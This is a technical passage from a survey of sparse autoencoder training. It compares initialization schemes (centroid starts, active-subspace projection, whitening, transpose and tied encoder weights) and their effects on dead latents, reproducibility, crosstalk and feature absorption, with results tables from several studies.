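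### Whether data-based starts make dictionaries more reproducible

Nobody has yet shown that drawing the starting directions from data makes SAEs more consistent between runs. The best-known positive result on consistency is from *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), which requires every decoder direction to be a weighted average of k-means centroids, with non-negative weights that sum to one. On DINOv2, a relaxed version that allows small deviations reached an average cosine similarity of 0.927 between runs, compared with 0.542 for an ordinary TopK SAE.

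However, their code starts each decoder direction at a single centroid and uses the same centroids in every run, so the decoders are identical before training. To separate the effect of this initialization from that of the constraint, Brzozowski and Chung initialized an ordinary TopK SAE with the same centroids. The distances below are one minus the average cosine similarity after Hungarian matching, so lower means more similar. R² is the share of variance that the SAE reconstructs.

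| Start | Constraint | Distance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M | R², DINOv2 | R², Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 0.433 | 0.200 | 0.573 | 0.937 |
| Shared centroids | Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.170 | 0.542 | 0.758 |
| Shared centroids | None | 0.068 | 0.112 | 0.570 | 0.914 |

The shared start produced more agreement without the constraint than with it. In another experiment, Brzozowski and Chung gave archetypal SAEs a different random start in each run. They measured distance to the nearest direction instead of matching directions one-to-one. After 50 million tokens, the distance between the SAEs had fallen from 0.88 to about 0.35, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. The constraint therefore slowed convergence in their setup, which covered one layer of Pythia and, for the table, DINOv2 on images of rabbits.

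Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability (agreement at the end of training) from stabilization (convergence from different starting points). Only stabilization is evidence that the data determine the dictionary, because reusing a random seed could also produce stability, whether or not the latents are real.

In the table, the centroid start gave slightly worse reconstruction than the random start on both models, so Anthropic's improvement doesn't extend to every data-based start. Averaging many activations into a centroid may blur the features that a single activation contains.

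A fair test of reproducibility would draw a new sample of activations for each run and track the distance between dictionaries from the first training step. No published study seems to have done this, but drawing the starting directions from data would probably improve reproducibility only modestly. Two independent samples would contain mostly the same common features, which already reappear from random starts. The samples would differ in their rare features, which account for much of the disagreement between dictionaries.

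Other changes have more support. In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung keep the dot product of each encoder row and its decoder direction at one throughout training and report closer agreement between runs with different seeds.

Gerasimov and colleagues initialize the decoders of new SAEs with directions that earlier SAEs learned. They pool the decoder directions from several runs, remove near duplicates and keep the 16,384 that reappear most often. After brief tuning on about 2 million tokens, the new SAE had fewer unstable latents than an ordinary SAE and nearly the same reconstruction quality. Starting from the directions that reappear least often gave worse reconstructions than a random start with the same amount of tuning. The method achieves its reproducibility by selecting directions that have already recurred, and it requires several full training runs before the final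 one.

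## Starting when the activations vary in only a few directions

Centering removes the dead latents that the activation mean causes, but on Evo1 most latents still start dead. Simon and colleagues found that 96% of latents were dead at the start of training with a zero bias, and 73% with centering. After training, about 58% of the centered SAE's latents were still dead.

The remaining cause is that Evo1's activations vary around their mean almost entirely in a few directions. They have 4,096 dimensions, but four principal components account for 99% of the variance. Principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered so that each captures as much of the remaining variance as possible.

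### How a few components decide every selection

After centering, each latent's pre-activation averages zero across inputs, so it is positive on some of them. Evo1's remaining dead latents are dead because TopK never selects them, not because their pre-activations are always negative.

Write v_j for the j-th component and λ_j for the variance along it (unrelated to the L1 coefficient λ). The pre-activation of latent i then has the variance

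Σ_j λ_j (w_i · v_j)²

If all the λ_j are equal, latents with unit-length encoder rows all have the same variance, so none has an advantage over the others. If a few λ_j are far larger than the rest, a latent's variance depends almost entirely on how well its random encoder row lines up with those few components.

In the extreme case, the activations vary along a single component, v_1. Each latent's pre-activation is then the input's position along v_1 multiplied by a fixed number, w_i · v_1. The k latents with the largest values of w_i · v_1 fire on every input on one side of the mean, and the k with the most negative values fire on every input on the other side. Only 2k latents ever fire, or 128 out of 8,192 for k = 64.

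A rough calculation extends this to m components. When a random row is multiplied by √d, its coordinates along the components are m standard normal numbers, with combined length r. The latent scores highest on inputs that point the same way as its row within the m dimensions, and that score is r in matching units. The threshold for entering the top k is t_k from the earlier formula, which is 2.42 for these settings, so the latent is dead if r is below 2.42. Provided that the inputs cover every direction, this makes 98% of latents dead for one component, 95% for two, 79% for four and 34% for eight. With several dozen components, almost none are dead.

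The 79% for four components is close to the 73% measured on Evo1, but the match is partly luck, because Evo1's four components are unequal and the other 1% of the variance also has an effect. Simon and colleagues found that live latents on Evo1 had 2.9 times the median variance of dead ones, with no sharp cut-off between the two groups. Some latents with moderate variance die because they follow the same pattern as a stronger latent at a smaller amplitude, so they peak when it does and never outrank it.

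### Two versions of effective rank

Effective rank measures how many directions carry the variation. If p_j is the share of component j in the total, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ_j p_j ln p_j)

Ten equal shares give a value of 10, and a single share of 100% gives 1. SAE papers calculate these shares in two ways. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) use the singular values of the centered activations, which are proportional to the standard deviations along the components. Simon and colleagues use the variances, which are the squares of those standard deviations. Squaring exaggerates the differences, so the second method gives a lower value unless all the non-zero shares are equal. For singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1, the first method gives about 2.2 and the second about 1.2.

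The gap can be very large on real activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that the first component holds 97% of the raw variance in the middle of GPT-2. Even if the other 767 components shared the remaining 3% equally, the variance version would be only 1.4, while the singular-value version would be about 390.

That 1.4 would wrongly signal a problem, because GPT-2 has massive activations only on first tokens. On all other tokens, latents compete much more evenly than the raw variance suggests. Simon and colleagues therefore apply LayerNorm to each token before measuring effective rank, as they do for γ. On layer 11 of GPT-2, where centering is enough, they then get an effective rank of 46% of the dimensions.

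They suggest that centering is not enough when the effective rank, in their version, is below about 2% of the dimensions. These are some of their results for the layer of each model with the most dead latents after centering:

| Model and layer | Effective rank, % of dimensions | Dead at the start, zero bias | Dead at the start, centered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo1, 14 | 0.07 | 95.9% | 73.0% |
| DINOv3-7B, 1 | 0.12 | 74.6% | 23.5% |
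| ESM2-3B, 1 | 1.22 | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| DINOv2-L, 1 | 1.30 | 55.8% | 2.3% |
| ESM3, 1 | 1.44 | 98.9% | 20.8% |
| ProGen2-base, 1 | 1.44 | 59.5% | 22.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, 4 | 1.80 | 61.4% | 0.0% |
| ProGen2-Large, 1 | 1.85 | 51.0% | 0.5% |
| AlphaFold3 | 8.13 | 99.0% | 1.0% |

The 2% rule identifies every bad case, but three of the eight layers below 2% needed only centering. A lower relative effective rank also does not always mean more dead latents. DINOv3-7B has a tenth of ESM2-3B's relative effective rank but slightly fewer dead latents. A low value is therefore a good reason to count the dead latents directly, which takes one pass over a batch. Outside Evo1, the problem mostly affects the earliest layers, where death rates of 20–25% are also easier to repair through training.

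### Active Subspace Initialization

Wang and colleagues studied this problem in the attention layers of language models, which add their outputs to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. Calculated from singular values, the effective rank of attention outputs is about 60% of the number of dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. They trace the lower rank to the matrix that combines the attention heads, whose output subspaces overlap.

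There are exceptions. In the middle layer of Qwen3-4B, the residual stream has a lower effective rank (990) than the attention output (1,122).

SAEs trained on attention outputs also have many more dead latents than SAEs trained on the residual stream. On layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 latents and k = 64, 76% were dead after training on the attention output and 0.06% after training on the residual stream. But effective rank alone can't explain how many latents die. With k = 32, 46% of latents were dead in the SAE trained on layer 15's residual stream and 0.3% in the one trained on layer 23's, although the two streams have almost the same effective rank (3,611 and 3,634).

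Their remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, starts every latent inside the subspace where the activations vary most:

1. Collect a sample of activations and subtract its mean.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of the sample, which gives the principal components in order.
3. Put the first d_init components into the columns of a matrix V.
4. Draw random decoder directions as usual and project them onto the subspace: W_dec ← V Vᵀ W_dec.
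5. Set the encoder to the decoder's transpose, so that each latent reads the direction it writes.

The projection shortens a random vector to about 43% of its length when d_init = 768 in 4,096 dimensions, so the norms need to be set afterwards. Training is otherwise unchanged, and the latents can leave the subspace once it begins.

Wang and colleagues used d_init = 768 by default and found that values from 256 to 2,048 worked on Llama-3.1-8B. Much smaller values did worse, probably because the subspace then misses information needed for reconstruction. Initializing in random subspaces of the same size gave worse results on every metric than ordinary initialization, so the benefit comes from choosing the right directions rather than just using fewer. The method made little difference on the residual stream, which is close to full rank.

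The main test used the attention output of layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 latents, k = 50 and three seeds:

| Method | Dead latents | Normalized error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 16,144 | 0.334 |
| AuxK | 55 | 0.322 |
| Active Subspace Initialization | 4 | 0.317 |

The subspace start also had the lowest error on every other layer tested, but not always the fewest dead latents. On layer 7 it left 5,308 latents dead, compared with 98 for AuxK. Wang and colleagues suspect that a fixed d_init of 768 works less well on that layer because its effective rank is lower.

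### Scaling to a million latents, and the part SparseAdam played

The same trade-off appeared when Wang and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,000 to 1 million latents, with 800 million training tokens for each SAE. The subspace start reconstructed better than ordinary TopK and AuxK at every size, but at the largest sizes it left more latents dead than AuxK did. They conclude that many of the latents AuxK keeps alive contribute little to the reconstruction.

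An ordinary TopK SAE with 1 million latents had 87% dead latents. The paper's best-known result is reducing this to under 1%. The abstract attributes the reduction to subspace initialization alone, but in the experiments it also required a different optimizer, SparseAdam.

Ordinary Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second to set the step size. While a latent is silent, its gradients are zero, so both averages decay. When it fires again, the divisor is far too small. With the decay rates that Wang and colleagues used (0.9 and 0.999), a single gradient after a long silence moves a parameter by about 32 times the learning rate in total, compared with about one times the learning rate for each gradient in a steady stream of similar ones. Such a jump can stop the latent from firing again. SparseAdam updates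 the averages and the parameters only where the gradient is nonzero, so the divisor doesn't shrink while the latent is silent.

This problem gets worse as the dictionary grows because latents in larger dictionaries fire less often. It is separate from the geometry of the activations, so SparseAdam may be worth trying with other initializations, though Simon and colleagues did not test this.

Starting in the subspace loses its advantage if too many latents are active early in training. Wang and colleagues found little improvement for JumpReLU SAEs when L0 began high and fell gradually, and none for TopK SAEs when k began high and fell gradually. When about half as many latents are active as there are dimensions, the latents' directions drift out of the subspace before the SAE becomes sparse. For such schedules, they recommend training on activations reduced to their leading components until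 L0 reaches its target, then folding the projection into the weights and continuing in the full space.

### Why the same start fails on Evo1

A projected latent has the pre-activation (V Vᵀ w_i) · x, which equals w_i · (V Vᵀ x), so it responds exactly as the unprojected latent would if the activation had no minor components. On Evo1 the minor components contribute almost nothing, so with d_init = 768 the latents with the largest pre-activations are the same as before.

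Simon and colleagues found low death rates on Evo1 only when d_init was 1 or 2. With a d_init of 1, every latent starts out pointing along the first component or directly against it, and with a d_init of 2, thousands of latents all lie in one plane. Few latents are dead with these settings, but the initialization gives up the variety of directions that a large dictionary is meant to provide.

The argument also leaves it unclear why the method works on attention outputs. These vary along hundreds of components, so by the rough calculation above, a centered SAE should start with almost no dead latents. The latents that Wang and colleagues counted as dead after training must therefore have died for some other reason. Wang and colleagues leave the mechanism open, but mention optimization dynamics and competition between latents as possibilities.

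This initialization may help partly because the latents start closer to useful directions. A random direction within the 768-dimensional subspace that contains a feature has a typical cosine of 0.036 with that feature, compared with 0.016 for a random direction in all 4,096 dimensions.

The activation mean may explain another part of the gain. Wang and colleagues subtract the mean only when finding the components, and they start both biases at zero. Projecting the encoder rows onto the subspace removes their response to any part of the mean outside it, which lowers the effective γ. Wang and colleagues don't report γ for these attention outputs, so it is unclear how much of the gain a centered bias alone would have given. A centered bias can be combined with the subspace initialization without a drawback, and their group's own software now does so. Its documentation, OpenMOSS's *Sparse Autoencoder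 (SAE)*, recommends a geometric-median bias along with a subspace of about half the model's dimensions.

### Whitening and what it does to the loss

PCA whitening changes the data instead of the weights. It replaces each activation by its coordinates along the principal components, each divided by the standard deviation there:

y_j = v_j · (x − μ) / √(λ_j + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by nearly zero. After whitening, every direction has a variance of about one, so no component can dominate the selection. Whitening removed all dead latents at the start on every model that Simon and colleagues tested, including Evo1.

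They also tried partial whitening on Evo1, replacing each variance λ_j with λ_j^(1−α). The share of dead latents fell steadily as α rose from zero and reached 0% at about α = 0.6. At that setting, variances that originally differed by a factor of a million still differ by a factor of about 250, so eliminating dead latents didn't require making the variances equal.

Z-scoring, which divides each original dimension by its own standard deviation, is not a substitute. If two dimensions are always equal to each other, z-scoring gives both a variance of one, but the data still lie on a line. On Evo1, z-scoring lowered the share of dead features only from 73% to 49%.

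The drawback of whitening is its effect on the training objective. If e is the reconstruction error in the original space, the squared error of the whitened activations is

Σ_j (v_j · e)² / λ_j

If one component has 1,000 times the variance of another, an error of the same size counts a thousandth as much along the first as along the second. The SAE must therefore reconstruct low-variance directions as accurately, relative to their variance, as high-variance ones. Some low-variance directions may hold real features and others only noise.

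Simon and colleagues cite *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) as evidence that this reweighting improves feature quality, but that paper tests whitened inputs with the ordinary reconstruction loss, not the reweighted one. Sarawatula and Klindt feed whitened activations to the SAE and compute the sparsity penalty on the resulting latents, then convert the SAE's output back to the original scale before measuring the reconstruction error.

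They trained SAEs with and without whitening on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B and scored them on SAEBench, a set of standard tests. Sparse probing measures how accurately a single latent can classify texts. SCR (spurious correlation removal) and TPP (targeted probe perturbation) measure whether removing a few latents changes one concept without disturbing others. Higher is better on all four measures.

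| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| SCR | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| TPP | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

The gain in sparse probing is solid and about the same size for both sparsity rules. The gains in SCR and TPP are significant only for ReLU, for which Sarawatula and Klindt report increases of 54% and 372%. Both increases are relative to very low baselines, and the whitened ReLU SAEs still score below the unwhitened TopK ones. The ReLU comparison also uses the same penalty coefficients with and without whitening, so L0 may differ between the two. The SCR and TPP gains disappear in the TopK comparison, which fixes the number of active latents.

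Sarawatula and Klindt also argue that whitening makes training less sensitive to initialization. They base this on a simulation with two-dimensional data, in which they scored every possible pair of dictionary directions. After whitening, the sparsest pairs were also closest to the true directions. They did not compare SAEs trained on real activations from different random initializations.

Their procedure suggests a way to get the balanced initialization that whitening gives without training on whitened activations. A latent with coordinates a_j in whitened space has the same pre-activation as an ordinary latent with the encoder row Σ_j (a_j/√λ_j) v_j. One could initialize an ordinary SAE with those encoder rows and train it on unmodified activations. On Evo1 this should leave no latents dead at the start, although training might bring the imbalance back. Nobody seems to have tried it.

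### Removing the largest component instead

When a single component dominates, removing it may be enough. Delisle and Tan subtract the first component from the centered activations, train the SAE on the rest, and add the component back to the reconstruction. In their tests on Qwen-2.5-7B, where the first component holds 99.9% of the variance, whitening lowered the error outside that component by 39.4% and removal lowered it by 37.6%. But whitening raised the total error to 2.4 times that of a standard SAE, while removal reduced the total error.

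Delisle and Tan also tested a fix that changed only the initialization. In an ordinary TopK SAE on GPT-2, about 65 latents each reconstruct a piece of the first component, and the set differs from seed to seed. They started one latent exactly along the component and let it train freely. Across ten seeds, the median number of latents reconstructing the component fell from 65 to one, and the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared in another run rose from 5.5% to 68%. However, reconstruction outside the component got worse, with the unexplained share of the variance there rising from 14.9% to 16.5%.

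These experiments measured reconstruction and reproducibility, not dead latents. Evo1 would be a good next test because removing its four largest components would leave 1% of the variance. If that 1% is spread over enough directions, the remaining latents could have similar chances of activating.

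## Starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose, and whether to keep the two tied

Once a latent has a decoder direction, its encoder row can start as an unrelated random vector or as a copy of that direction. Copying is known as transpose initialization because it sets

W_enc = c W_decᵀ

for some positive scale c. Training then changes the two matrices separately. With tied weights, by contrast, the encoder stays equal to the decoder's transpose throughout training.

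*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) explains that the encoder and decoder start as transposes so that each latent initially writes roughly the direction it detects. Which matrix is initialized first makes no practical difference. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, the encoder is initialized randomly and the decoder starts as its normalized transpose.

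Copying random decoder directions into the encoder doesn't change how many latents fire on the first batch, so any benefit must arise during training. The encoder rows are random directions either way, and the formulas for γ give the same share of dead latents.

### Why the first updates favour a matched pair

The argument below is a derivation from the SAE's equations, not a measurement. It assumes a shared bias, decoder directions of length one and an encoder bias of zero, and it writes x̃ for the centered input x − b_pre. For an active latent, the gradient of the squared error with respect to its activation is

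∂L/∂z_i = −2 d_i · (x − x̂)

Let r_i be the part of x̃ that the other active latents leave unexplained. Then x − x̂ = r_i − z_i d_i, and because d_i has length one,

∂L/∂z_i = −2 (d_i · r_i − z_i)

Gradient descent therefore moves the activation toward d_i · r_i, which is the best value for that latent on that input. Early in training, the other latents reconstruct little of the input, so this value is close to d_i · x̃.

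If the encoder row is a positive multiple of d_i, the latent can be active only when d_i · x̃ is positive, so its target is positive on every input that activates it. If the encoder row is independent of d_i, the sign of d_i · x̃ is unrelated to whether the latent is active. The target is then negative on about half of the inputs that activate the latent, and on those inputs training pushes the activation toward zero.

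For example, take x̃ = (3, 4) and a latent with the encoder row (0.3, 0.4), whose activation is 2.5. With the matched decoder direction (0.6, 0.8), the target activation is 5, and one step of gradient descent on the encoder with a learning rate of 0.01 raises the activation to 3.75. With the unrelated direction (0.6, −0.8), the target is −1.4, and the same step lowers the activation to 0.55. If the decoder doesn't change, a second step switches the latent off for this input.

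In real training, the decoder also moves toward the error. If both matrices train in this example, the first step turns the decoder direction to about (0.80, −0.60), which is nearly perpendicular to the input. After the second step, the activation is 0.29 and the target has risen to 0.31, so the latent stays active. An unmatched latent can therefore recover, but only if its decoder turns toward the input before the latent stops activating. Under TopK it has less time, because the latent can drop out of the top k as its activation falls.

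Suppose the SAE uses ReLU and the centered data are symmetric and spread equally in all directions. While reconstructions are still small, the update to encoder row w_i, averaged over many inputs, points along the decoder direction d_i, and the average update to d_i points along w_i. Training therefore turns the two vectors toward each other even if they start out different, and starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose skips this phase.

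A latent that rarely fires has few inputs to average over. With 2 million latents and k = 32, the average latent fires on about one token in 62,500, or about twice in a batch of 131,072 tokens, the size Gao and colleagues mostly use. Both of those inputs can easily push its weights in the wrong direction. If this argument is right, copying should help more as the dictionary grows relative to k.

Starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose also gives a large dictionary a useful reconstruction before training. For data spread evenly over 768 dimensions, the 32 best-aligned of 2 million random directions have cosines of about 0.16 with the input. With suitably scaled activations, their sum would explain about 45% of the input's squared length. An independent decoder would explain nothing on average, because the selected latents' decoder directions would be unrelated to the input. Gao and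 colleagues note that in the limit of infinitely many latents, the transpose initialization is optimal before any training.

A matched latent's activation can still fall at first, because it can start above its target if the encoder row is long or several active latents overlap. But the target is positive as long as the other latents haven't already accounted for the input's component along d_i, so the activation settles at a positive value instead of falling to zero.

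### What Gao and colleagues measured

In their main experiment on dead latents, Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with 2 million latents and k = 32 on GPT-2 small, with and without the transpose initialization and AuxK. With neither, up to 90% of latents were dead. With either or both, the number of dead latents rose sharply early in training and then generally declined. They attribute most of the improvement to using both.

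With b_pre starting at the geometric median, an average latent would fire about 160 times in the window of 10 million tokens, so very few of the 90% can have been dead from the start. Most must have died during training, when the gradient argument applies.

The early spike shows that a matched start doesn't prevent all of these deaths. The later decline fits what Simon and colleagues saw on synthetic data, where outranked latents became active again as the live latents' activations fell. A matched latent that returns to the top k is likely to have a positive target and remain in the top k, while an unmatched one may soon drop out again. Gao and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

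In a second experiment, with about 131,000 latents and the same k, starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose substantially lowered reconstruction error. This matters because a low dead count alone could come from latents that fire without contributing anything. The paper's rule for the encoder's initial length, tested in the same experiment, made no difference once the encoder was matched to the decoder.

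Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, trained on GPT-4 with 16 million latents and both measures, had 7% dead latents. They couldn't train it to convergence, so the share might have fallen further. They contrast it with a 34-million-latent SAE from Anthropic that had only 12 million live latents. Anthropic had independently adopted the transpose initialization by April 2024. If that SAE used it, the initialization alone is not enough to keep most latents from dying at that size.

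Anthropic got under 1% dead latents with a setup that changed several things at once, including starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose. The team used this setup to train SAEs with up to a few million latents without trouble, whereas its 2023 setup had often produced many dead or nearly identical latents at large sizes.

Resampling provides older, weaker evidence. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues gave each revived latent an encoder row that matched its decoder direction. Nanda, in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, gave revived latents fresh random weights instead, and about 60% of the dictionary ended up in the cluster of very rare latents. In the main SAE of Bricken and colleagues, 7% of latents were in that cluster and 4% were dead. Nanda suggests the simpler resampling as a possible cause. But the two SAEs also differed in size and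 were trained on activations from different language models. Bricken and colleagues also took their new directions from badly reconstructed inputs, which may have helped more than the matching did.

The published ablations cover only TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small, at one value of k. Still, starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose adds no computation at run time and no parameter beyond the encoder's scale, so it doesn't need very strong evidence to be justified as a default for SAEs.

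### Tied weights and crosstalk

The encoder can also be kept equal to the decoder's transpose throughout training, as Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) did in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They expected the direction that detects a feature to be nearly the same as the one that defines it. They also tied the weights because this halves the memory needed to store them and leaves only one vector per feature to interpret.

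Tying the encoder to the decoder didn't reduce the performance of SAEs trained on the residual stream. On MLP activations, tying sometimes reduced performance, and many latents died. In an MLP dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, sometimes fewer than half the latents were active enough to interpret, although the share was higher in early layers. Using separate encoder and decoder matrices kept more of the MLP latents alive.

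Bricken and colleagues, who worked on MLP activations, used separate encoder and decoder matrices. They observed that when latents had similar decoder directions, their encoder rows were offset from those directions in a way that reduces crosstalk, the response of one latent to another latent's feature.

For example, suppose feature A has direction (1, 0) and feature B has direction (0.8, 0.6), so their cosine similarity is 0.8. A latent whose encoder row is (1, 0) gives 1 when only A is present at strength 1, but it also gives 0.8 when only B is present at that strength. The encoder row (1, −4/3) gives 1 for A and 0 for B, but a tied latent can't use that row if its decoder direction is (1, 0).

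A tied SAE can suppress the false response in other ways, but each has a drawback. An encoder bias of −0.8 removes it but also cuts the correct activation from 1 to 0.2. A JumpReLU threshold of 0.9 keeps the correct activation at 1, but B at strength 2 produces a response of 1.6, which passes the threshold. The free encoder row also has a drawback, because its length of 5/3 amplifies any noise in the direction it reads.

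In this example, the cosine between the encoder row and the decoder direction is 0.6. In general, if an encoder row completely cancels a set of overlapping directions, the squared cosine is the share of the decoder direction's squared length that lies outside their span. A cosine of 0.5 would mean that only a quarter of the squared length lies outside the span.

That was the median Nanda measured, leaving out the very rare latents. The distribution had a large peak near 0.5 and a smaller one near 0.75. Nanda concludes that the encoder and decoder shouldn't be tied, because the decoder represents a feature while the encoder has to detect it despite interference from other features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports higher values for the Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma-2-9B, with layer averages of about 0.8 that drop to about 0.55 in early layers. The Llama Scope SAEs on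 Llama-3.1-8B have much lower averages than Gemma's.

These cosines between encoder and decoder weights depend on both initialization and training. They start at 1 when the encoder is initialized as the decoder's transpose and near 0 when the two are initialized independently, so a latent whose weights have hardly moved will still have a cosine close to its starting value. Training the same SAE from both initializations and comparing the cosines would separate the effect of initialization from that of training.

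### Feature absorption

A difference between encoder and decoder can also be a fault. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* studies latents that seem to represent a general feature but sometimes fail to fire when that feature is present. For example, a Gemma Scope latent that responds to tokens starting with S doesn't fire on "short". Another latent, specific to "short", has absorbed part of the general direction.

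The post reproduces this with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and a ReLU SAE with four latents. When the features are independent, the SAE recovers all of them. When one feature (the specific one) can occur only together with another (the general one), the latents behave as follows:

| Features present | General latent | Specific latent | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
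| General and specific | 0 | 1.42 | 1.42 |

With one latent per feature, the activations in the second row would sum to 2. Instead, the specific latent writes the combined direction of both features, which needs an activation of only √2 (about 1.41). The reconstruction is just as good and the L1 penalty is 29% lower, so training to minimize that penalty directly encourages the fault.

The general latent has to stay inactive when both features are present. The simplest way to do this is for its encoder to use the general direction minus the specific one while its decoder uses the general direction alone. Tying the weights prevents this, and in the toy model it restores one clean latent per feature. Tying also worked with ten overlapping features in nine dimensions, but the reconstruction error was no longer zero.

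Absorption doesn't require a perfect hierarchy. In one variant, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. With a weak L1 penalty, the general latent still fired when both features were present, at 0.61 instead of 1. With a penalty four times as strong, it didn't fire on those inputs. Letting the general feature's strength vary slightly produced partial absorption, in which the general latent fired weakly on some inputs containing both features to correct the reconstruction.

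The dispute over tying is about how to interpret a low cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder directions. In the crosstalk example, the encoder subtracts B's direction because B would otherwise cause a false response. In the absorption example, the two features' directions are perpendicular, so there is no crosstalk to remove, and the subtraction stops the latent from responding in some cases where it should. The cosine for the general latent is then about 0.71, well within the range found in real SAEs. A commenter on the post objects that tied SAEs are much less sparse on real problems, and that the latents of untied SAEs are mostly interpretable anyway. A co-author of the post later argues that a difference between encoder and decoder doesn't prove that untying gives better latents, because absorption also produces that difference.

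The follow-up post, *Broken Latents*, weakens the case for tying. Tied JumpReLU SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B still showed absorption or something like it. *Broken Latents* investigates the cause by varying the number of latents in the toy model. With more latents than features, the tied SAE learned each feature once and the spare latents died, while an untied one also learned a duplicate and a latent for a combination of two features. With five latents for 20 features, tying no longer helped. When a feature too weak to get its own latent always accompanied two stronger ones, the latents for both stronger features absorbed part of it.

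The post suggests that tied SAEs resist absorption because they tend to learn perpendicular directions, their only way to reduce interference between latents. This works in a toy model with few features, but a real dictionary has far more latents than dimensions, so its directions can't all be perpendicular. With five latents, the tied SAE fails even though its latents are still perpendicular to each other, because it can no longer reconstruct its input perfectly and learns mixed latents instead. If language models have more features than the dictionary has latents, the five-latent case is the realistic one.

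### A softer constraint on real models

Brzozowski and Chung tested tied weights on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 latents. Tying reduced the number of dead latents but worsened reconstruction. The lower death rate agrees with the gradient argument, since tying keeps each latent's encoder and decoder directions matched for the whole run. Cunningham and colleagues found the opposite effect on dead latents when they trained on MLP activations. Their SAEs had no decoder bias, so the latents had to reconstruct the activation mean, which may explain part of the difference.

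Brzozowski and Chung propose keeping only the dot product of each encoder row and its decoder direction fixed, at one. For a single latent and a single input, perfect reconstruction requires x = (w · x) d. The input must then be a multiple of d, and substituting that multiple gives w · d = 1. They build the constraint into the encoder by computing each row from a free vector a_i:

w_i = a_i + ((1 − a_i · d_i) / ‖d_i‖²) d_i

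This equals d_i/‖d_i‖² plus the part of a_i perpendicular to d_i. If every a_i starts at zero, the encoder starts as the decoder's transpose up to scale, and training can then add any component perpendicular to d_i. The vector (1, −4/3) from the crosstalk example satisfies the constraint exactly, since it is A's direction plus a perpendicular correction and its dot product with A is one, but a constraint on the cosine would have excluded it.

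In ordinary SAEs, the dot products cluster near zero and near one. Latents with higher dot products were more likely to have a counterpart in a second SAE (correlation 0.65) and to have an explanation that predicts where they fire (0.32). A reader of Nanda's replication had noticed something similar in a plot by Bricken and colleagues, where the useful latents had dot products close to one and the very rare latents had dot products spread evenly around zero.

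With the constraint, dead latents fell to nearly zero on both models, compared with about 20% in ordinary ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents. Reconstruction improved for ReLU at every sparsity level tested, and for TopK when few latents were active. The advantage remained when training grew from 50 million to 500 million tokens. Brzozowski and Chung don't state how they initialized the ordinary SAEs' encoders, so some of the gain could come from better initialization rather than the constraint.

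The constraint doesn't rule out absorption. In the toy model, the general latent's encoder direction is its own direction minus a perpendicular one, so its dot product with the decoder direction is still one. SCR, the spurious-correlation test from SAEBench, measures whether latents separate concepts, not whether they fire every time they should. On SCR, the constrained SAEs did better throughout on Pythia, but slightly worse on Gemma when L0 was at most 110.

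For ordinary use, initializing the encoder as the decoder's transpose and then training the two untied, as Gao and colleagues did, still looks best. This keeps the early benefit of matched weights without the worse reconstruction that comes from tying them. The dot-product constraint is promising, but it has been tried on only two small models.

### Transcoders and crosscoders

In a transcoder, a latent reads from one space and writes to another, so its decoder direction may not indicate what its encoder should detect. The transpose has the right shape when the MLP's input and output have the same number of dimensions, but it may still be a poor starting point. The target activation is about d_i · (y − μ_y), where y is the output to be predicted. A latent that reads d_i from the input has a positive target only if inputs pointing along d_i tend to come with outputs pointing the same way.

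Starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose plausibly helps some transcoders too. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses transcoders with untied weights to predict Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream after an MLP from the stream before it. Since the MLP adds its output to the stream, the two vectors have much in common, and a transpose start should retain some of its benefit. When the target is the MLP's output alone, the input and target need not be similar.

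The gradient equations suggest a replacement that works in either case. A latent's decoder direction should point toward the average output on the inputs that activate it, with stronger activations counting for more:

d_i ∝ average of z_i (y − μ_y)

For an SAE, y is x. If the centered data are symmetric and spread equally in all directions, this average points along w_i, so the transpose is a special case. For a transcoder, one pass over a large sample would estimate this average, although latents that rarely fire would need many tokens.

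Starting the decoder at zero gives the same result with less work. If b_dec starts at the output mean, the first step of plain gradient descent moves each decoder direction along exactly this average. The encoder gets no gradient on that step, because its gradient has d_i as a factor and d_i is still zero, but afterward the encoder and decoder directions are matched according to the data. The decoder directions can't be constrained to length one, at least at first.

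*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) starts the decoder at zero and builds the encoder from the language model's weights. Each neuron in a Gemma 3 MLP has two input vectors, called gate and up, and multiplies their responses. The method sets each encoder row to a sum or difference of one neuron's two vectors, with random signs and 10% noise. On layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with about 262,000 latents, 92% of encoder rows had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a neuron after training, compared with 11% from a random start. For the decoder, the figures were 93% and 12%.

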